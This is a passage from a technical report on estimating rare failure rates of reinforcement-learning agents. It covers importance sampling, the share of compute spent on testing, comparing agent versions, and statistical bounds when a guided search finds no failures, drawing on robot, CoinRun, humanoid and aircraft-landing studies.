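A robot experiment is closer to the maze problem. In *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (2026), He, Tian and colleagues trained a simulated four-legged robot to cross uneven ground. Its initial failure rate was 3.58 in 10,000, so observing 100 failures would have taken about 280,000 random tests. They used a learned risk model and importance sampling to estimate the rate from about 120,000 tests per version.

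Further training on randomly chosen terrain hardly helped; the best result was 3.57 failures in 10,000. Training on terrain picked by the risk model, combined with switching between the old and new policies, reduced the rate to 2.43. Changing the switching threshold then reduced it to 1.47 without more training. The random and guided runs used different training settings, so the choice of terrain may not explain the whole difference.

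In matched episodes, the improved robot succeeded 681 times where the original had failed, but failed 335 times where the original had succeeded. Rerunning only the original failures would have missed all 335. Because He and colleagues used the same risk model to pick training terrain, switch policies and pick tests, a type of failure that the model missed could go unnoticed at every stage.

Unequal weights also make some tests less informative. In an experiment with a real robot arm, 50 importance-weighted trials had an effective sample size of about 12.

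### What testing adds to the compute bill

When failures become ten times rarer, a developer who tests only at random needs ten times as many tests to observe the same number of them. In CoinRun, training took 256 million steps and an episode takes about 128. At that length, showing that the failure rate is below one in 100,000 takes 300,000 tests without a failure, or about 38 million steps, which is 15% of the training budget. Showing that it is below one in a million takes about 384 million steps, or one and a half times the training budget. A test step usually takes less compute than a training step because the network's weights don't change, but this saves little if the simulator uses most of the compute.

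Adding training mazes can make testing a larger share of the total work. Increasing the RandomMazes training set from 1,000 to 256,000 mazes, with the same training budget, reduced failures on new mazes from 31.9% to 0.8%. The average number of random tests needed to find a failure therefore rose from about 3 to 125. If mazes are scarce, testing also uses up mazes that the agent could have trained on.

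With longer training, the balance between training and testing depends on how quickly failures become rarer. By the scaling trends Hilton and colleagues measured in CoinRun, reducing the failure rate tenfold takes 120 to 320 times as much training compute and ten times as many test episodes. Each episode would use more compute because the network would be larger, but testing wouldn't necessarily become a larger share of the total. With the humanoid, failures became so rare within 300,000 training episodes that random testing took more episodes than training.

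Comparing versions of an agent multiplies the testing required. Uesato and colleagues used eight million episodes and 231 CPU-days to measure the failure rates of 50 versions of the humanoid agent, saved at different points in training. A training run took eight hours on 32 CPU workers and one GPU, or about 11 CPU-days if each worker used one CPU. The failure rate did not fall steadily during training, so the researchers could not safely skip these tests and choose the last version.

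In a separate comparison, 36 of the 50 versions had not failed once after about 500,000 random tests in total, so those tests could not rank them. Guided tests helped select a version more than three times as robust as the one chosen by random testing.

### When a search finds nothing

A guided search that finds no failures may give a weaker guarantee than the same number of random tests. The usual upper limit on the failure rate assumes that every failure counts equally, so Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026) derive a limit for importance-weighted tests in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*. They mix guided tests with random ones to keep the weights from becoming too large. If half of n tests are random and no test fails, their formula gives a 95% limit of about 17/n, compared with 3/n for purely random testing. Their formula is cautious, but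 even applying the 3/n rule to the random half alone gives 6/n, twice the limit for purely random testing.

The guided half adds nothing to this guarantee because a search can miss every failure by testing the wrong places. A search that finds the dangerous region can be much more useful than random tests. In a simulated braking task, the gap between the limit that Dietrich and colleagues calculated and the true failure rate shrank roughly in proportion to 1/n, compared with 1/√n for random tests.

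A search that finds no failures is further evidence of robustness only if there is reason to believe it would have found one. A developer can check this by running the same search on agents known to fail, such as earlier versions or agents with a planted fault. The predictor of Uesato and colleagues needed an average of 19 to 56 tests to find a failure, depending on the humanoid agent. If it found none in 10,000 tests of a new agent, that agent would probably have fewer failures of the kinds the predictor was trained on, but it could still fail in other ways.

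The search also has to target the current agent, as the retrained KataGo adversary showed, and look for more than one kind of failure. Lipkis and Agogino studied an automated aircraft landing in gusty wind in *Discovery and Analysis of Rare High-Impact Failure Modes Using Adversarial RL-Informed Sampling* (NASA, 2023). They note that a common search method tends to return minor variations of the same failure, which can lead importance sampling to underestimate the total failure rate. They suggest calculating a separate upper limit from random tests, even if those tests find no failures.

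In a very small environment, a developer can test every case instead of a sample. An open 5-by-5 lava grid has only 13,800 placements of agent, goal and lava, and if neither the agent nor the environment is random, one run per placement is enough. A 16-by-16 maze has about 10⁷⁷ wall layouts, which is too many to test. Formal verification uses mathematics to prove that a network behaves correctly on a whole set of inputs without running each one, but Kohli and colleagues wrote in 2019 that such methods did not easily scale to modern networks.
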